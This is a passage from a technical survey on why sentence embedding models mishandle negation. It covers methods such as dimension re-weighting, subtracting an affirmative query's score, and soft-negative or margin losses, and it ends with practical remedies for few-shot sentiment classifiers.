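Training on one kind of negation did not always help with another. NevIR mostly tests negation inside passages, while ExcluIR tests exclusions in queries. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other, only the cross-encoder improved on both. The bi-encoder improved on a dataset only if its training data included that dataset. However, the generated examples in Petcu and colleagues' experiment did help a bi-encoder on NevIR, as did HedgeMPNet's triples. Bi-encoders probably learn particular uses of negation more readily than a general rule.

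### Re-weighting the dimensions of an embedding

Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and multiplies each dimension of its embeddings by a weight. The weights come from triplets of a sentence T, its paraphrase P and its negation N. For each dimension k, the method computes how much that dimension helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation:

v_k = T_k P_k / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − T_k N_k / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

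It averages v_k over the triplets and divides by the largest average to get v̄_k. The weight is then

w_k = e^(a · v̄_k) / Σⱼ e^(a · v̄ⱼ)

where a sets the strength of the effect, and a = 0 leaves all dimensions equal.

An invented encoder has three dimensions, one each for subject, wording and polarity. A sentence has the vector (6, 3, 2)/7, its negation (6, 3, −2)/7 and a paraphrase (6, −3, 2)/7. The sentence has a similarity of 41/49 ≈ 0.84 to its negation and 31/49 ≈ 0.63 to the paraphrase, so the encoder wrongly ranks the negation as closer. The values of v are 0, −18/49 and 8/49, and dividing by the largest gives 0, −2.25 and 1. With a = 0.5, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.32 : 1.65. After weighting, the similarity is 0.55 to the negation and 0.96 to the paraphrase.

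Cao learned weights from simple negations in STS-B and from the harder items in SemAntoNeg. The table gives average accuracy on SemAntoNeg in percent.

| Encoders | Source of the weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight universal encoders | STS-B | 58.6 | 61.0 |
| Eight universal encoders | 200 SemAntoNeg triplets | 59.2 | 73.7 |
| Eight universal encoders | 1,000 SemAntoNeg triplets | 59.2 | 75.2 |
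| Two older encoders | 200 SemAntoNeg triplets | 33.8 | 45.1 |
| Two older encoders | 1,000 SemAntoNeg triplets | 33.8 | 46.5 |

The gain of 14.5 points from 200 triplets is large for a method that trains no network. Some of it may be specific to the test, because SemAntoNeg reuses the same adjectives many times, and the weights from STS-B added only 2.4 points. The STS-B weights also lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 86.6 to 85.7. Cao reports this drop only for the STS-B weights, and the SemAntoNeg weights may lower the correlation more.

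If "not" adds the same δ to every sentence, its effect is still the same for every sentence after re-weighting. As long as the weighted vectors have similar lengths, the earlier geometric argument still limits such an encoder to two of every four SemAntoNeg items, or 50%. The universal encoders scored far above 50%, so their vectors must contain information about how "not" combines with particular adjectives. The older encoders stayed below 50%. This doesn't prove that they add a constant δ, but re-weighting did not reveal much else in their vectors.

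A few-shot head gains less from this method than a zero-shot classifier would, because logistic regression already learns its own weight for each dimension. Re-weighting could still help when the head is trained on only sixteen reviews. Cao did not test either kind of classifier.

### Subtracting the affirmative version

A simpler approach is to amplify the effect of the negation when computing the score. *NSFL* takes a negated question q₂ and its affirmative counterpart q₁, and scores a document d with

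2 · s(q₂, d) − s(q₁, d)

One method doubles the difference that the negation makes. Without any training, it raised paired accuracy on NevIR by 19 to 25 points. However, it is given information that a real system lacks, namely which question is negated and what its affirmative counterpart is.

*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) uses a similar rule for searches with exclusions. It extracts a short "trap query" that names the excluded concept, then subtracts λ times the trap query's similarity from the original score. The *NSFL* formula is the same rule with λ = 1/2, up to scale.

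Applied to a zero-shot classifier, the rule would encode both "I am not happy with this phone" and "I am happy with this phone". Let m be the score of the happy review, as before, and e the change that "not" makes. The combined score is

(m + e) − λm = (1 − λ)m + e

Suppose m = 0.14 and e = −0.09. The ordinary score is 0.05, so the classifier outputs "positive". With λ = 1/2 the score is −0.02, and the classifier correctly outputs "negative". For "This phone is great and does not come with a stylus", suppose m = 0.14 and e = −0.02. With λ = 1/2 the score is 0.05, still positive. With λ = 1 it is −0.02, so the classifier mislabels a favourable review because e is slightly negative. E-SENS showed a comparable trade-off on ExcluIR with four embedding models, where stronger subtraction filtered out more of the excluded documents but also lost relevant ones.

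### Limiting how far a negation moves

Soft-negative training tries to reduce the damage to other tasks. SNCSE, a method from 2022 for training encoders on unlabelled text, uses the negation of each sentence as a "soft negative", which should be less similar to the sentence than a match but not as distant as an unrelated text. Let Δ be the similarity of a sentence to its negation minus its similarity to a match. SNCSE adds the loss

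max(0, Δ + α) + max(0, −Δ − β)

which is zero only when Δ lies between −β and −α. For example, if α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and the match has a similarity of 0.95, the negation can have any similarity from 0.65 to 0.85. That is low enough to make δ much longer than at 0.95, but "not happy" remains close to "happy" by subject. However, the loss does not control the direction of δ. SNCSE's main results are also on sentence-similarity benchmarks, where negation rarely changes the right answer, so they are weak evidence about classifiers.

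Jørgensen and Breitung (2025), in *Margins in Contrastive Learning*, trained encoders for similarity and sentiment together. For each sentence in SST-2, they looked for similar sentences with the same label and with the opposite label, and joined them into triplets. Their best loss was

max(0, ‖A − P‖ − ‖A − N‖ + λ)

where A is the embedding of the sentence, P that of the neighbour with the same label, N that of the neighbour with the opposite label, and λ is a margin. A triplet stops affecting the encoder once N is further away than P by at least λ, so a small margin changes the encoder no more than necessary.

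With the encoder e5-small and a margin of 0.1, the weighted share of a sentence's 16 nearest neighbours that had the same label rose from 81.5% to 91.9%. The neighbours' similarity in meaning, as measured by a reference encoder, fell only from 85.5 to 83.7. SetFit's loss did worse on both measures, at 86.2% and 81.6. Jørgensen and Breitung did not test negation, but their way of choosing triplets suits it. If an encoder places "not good" close to "good", the search for similar sentences with opposite labels will tend to find such pairs. But the method needs a lot of data. Averaged over all their setups, the weighted share of same-label neighbours was 75.7% with 50 training examples, 76.3% with 5,000 and 86.2% with 50,000.

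### Evidence about the cause

The gains came quickly, which suggests that training data is a main cause of the problem. An encoder already trained on a billion sentence pairs became five times as accurate on NevIR after training on 248,000 triples. Another roughly tripled its score after one pass over about 2,100 examples. Such fast changes suggest that the networks could already represent negation, but that their original training did little to encourage it. The results from re-weighting and from *NSFL* support the same conclusion, since neither method adds any knowledge of negation to the network.

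Pooling is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the fine-tuned encoders improved while still compressing each text into one vector. By contrast, *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), which studies models that find objects in images from a description, attributes the problem to how these models split text into tokens. Its method merges each negation cue with the word it modifies and gives the cue extra weight. A similar change might help text encoders with long reviews.

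The remaining gap needs another explanation. HedgeMPNet reached about 40% on NevIR, as did both the bi-encoder that Petcu and colleagues trained on generated examples and GritLM, which had no special training on negation. Training on NevIR itself took a bi-encoder to about 50% and a cross-encoder about twice its size to over 70%. The gap between these two was about as wide before training, so training both on the same negation data did not close it. One would expect this if a single vector, computed without access to the question, cannot record every detail that could be relevant to a question.

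The losses in search suggest that the training objectives also conflict, since training for search pulls a statement and its denial together, while training on negation moves them apart. Petcu and colleagues conclude that training data may not be the only cause and that the objective and the underlying network also matter. Mistral-7B, a language model that reads the question and both passages together, reached 78% on NevIR after training, without a drop in its MS MARCO score.

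These limits should affect a sentiment classifier less because it needs only one direction. But gains on similarity tests may only partly carry over to it, as in Zhang and colleagues' intent experiment.

### Remedies for an existing classifier

Someone with a few labelled reviews can change the classifier or its inputs without retraining the encoder on a large dataset. It is worth first checking whether the encoder is good enough. Encode "happy", "not happy", "bad" and "not bad" versions of the same review and compute

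r = x(happy) − x(not happy) − x(bad) + x(not bad)

If "not" adds the same δ to both reviews, r is zero, and no linear head or pair of label sentences can label all four correctly. A zero-shot classifier can do so only if r · (p − n) is positive. Averaging over many such sets of four is more reliable than using one.

**Negated examples among the few shots.** If r is not close to zero, it is worth choosing examples that include both "not happy" and "not bad". The evidence for this is indirect, because the closest experiments tested prompted language models rather than embedding classifiers. When van den Elsen and colleagues added five NevIR examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 70.1% to 76.9%, but Mistral-7B's fell from 46.3% to 39.0%.

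SetFit's random pairing makes little use of the negated examples. Suppose the 16 reviews form eight minimal pairs, each with one positive and one negative review. Only eight of the 64 possible pairings of a positive review with a negative one are minimal pairs, so about five of the 40 mixed pairs that SetFit draws with its usual setting will be minimal pairs. Adding all eight to every pass would give the encoder more direct training on "not".

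**Label descriptions that state the negated case.** If "not" adds a constant vector δ, averaging the vectors of "good" and "not bad" for the positive label, and of "bad" and "not good" for the negative label, gives both labels the same vector. That vector is (g + b + δ)/2, where g and b are the vectors of "good" and "bad". Adding "not good" to the negative label without adding "not bad" to the positive one avoids this, but it pulls every review containing "not" towards "negative".

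Negated labels gave mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Affirmative label descriptions such as "The customer is disappointed" are safer because they don't depend on how the encoder handles "not". In emotion classification, a neutral label provides a suitable category for texts like "I'm not angry".

**Detecting cues before encoding.** Detecting negation cues is easier than deciding how they should affect the label. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* cites a 2012 system that reached an F1 of 91 using only features of the words. But even if the labels were otherwise perfect, a rule that flipped the label whenever a cue appeared would be right only on the 37% of negated SST-2 validation sentences where the negation decides the label.

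Medical search systems have long used NegEx and its successors, which find the scope of a negation around a medical term and discard negated mentions, so that "no sign of pneumonia" does not count as a mention of pneumonia. Van den Elsen and colleagues write that such methods work reasonably well in narrow clinical settings, but need tuning for each domain and do not improve much beyond simple patterns.

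Another option is to rewrite the negated sentence in affirmative terms. For example, a program can turn "Extinct volcanoes have not erupted in recent history" into "Extinct volcanoes erupted a long time ago" and give the model both sentences. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* reports that this raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the reading test CondaQA from 54.1% to 67.1%. RoBERTa had also trained on CondaQA's questions, so the result shows that the idea can work, but we can't tell from it how much a sentiment classifier would improve. For a review, a language model could rewrite "not happy" as "disappointed" before the encoder processes it. The rewrite would have to preserve understatement, because "not bad" is weaker than "good".

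A system can classify most reviews with a bi-encoder and send only those that contain a negation cue, such as "not", to a cross-encoder or a language model. With 10,000 reviews, two labels and a cue in 30% of the reviews, this takes 10,000 encoder passes and 6,000 cross-encoder passes, compared with 20,000 cross-encoder passes if the cross-encoder handles every review. If the second model is right on 85% of the reviews with a cue and the bi-encoder on 75%, overall accuracy is three percentage points higher than with the bi-encoder alone.

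The method helps only if the second model is better at this task, which the earlier comparisons do not guarantee. The cue detector also limits the method, because it will send a review containing "fails to impress" to the second model only if "fail" is on its list of cues. Testing both models on a few dozen sets of "happy", "not happy", "bad" and "not bad" reviews in the shop's own style would show whether the second model improves accuracy enough to justify using it.
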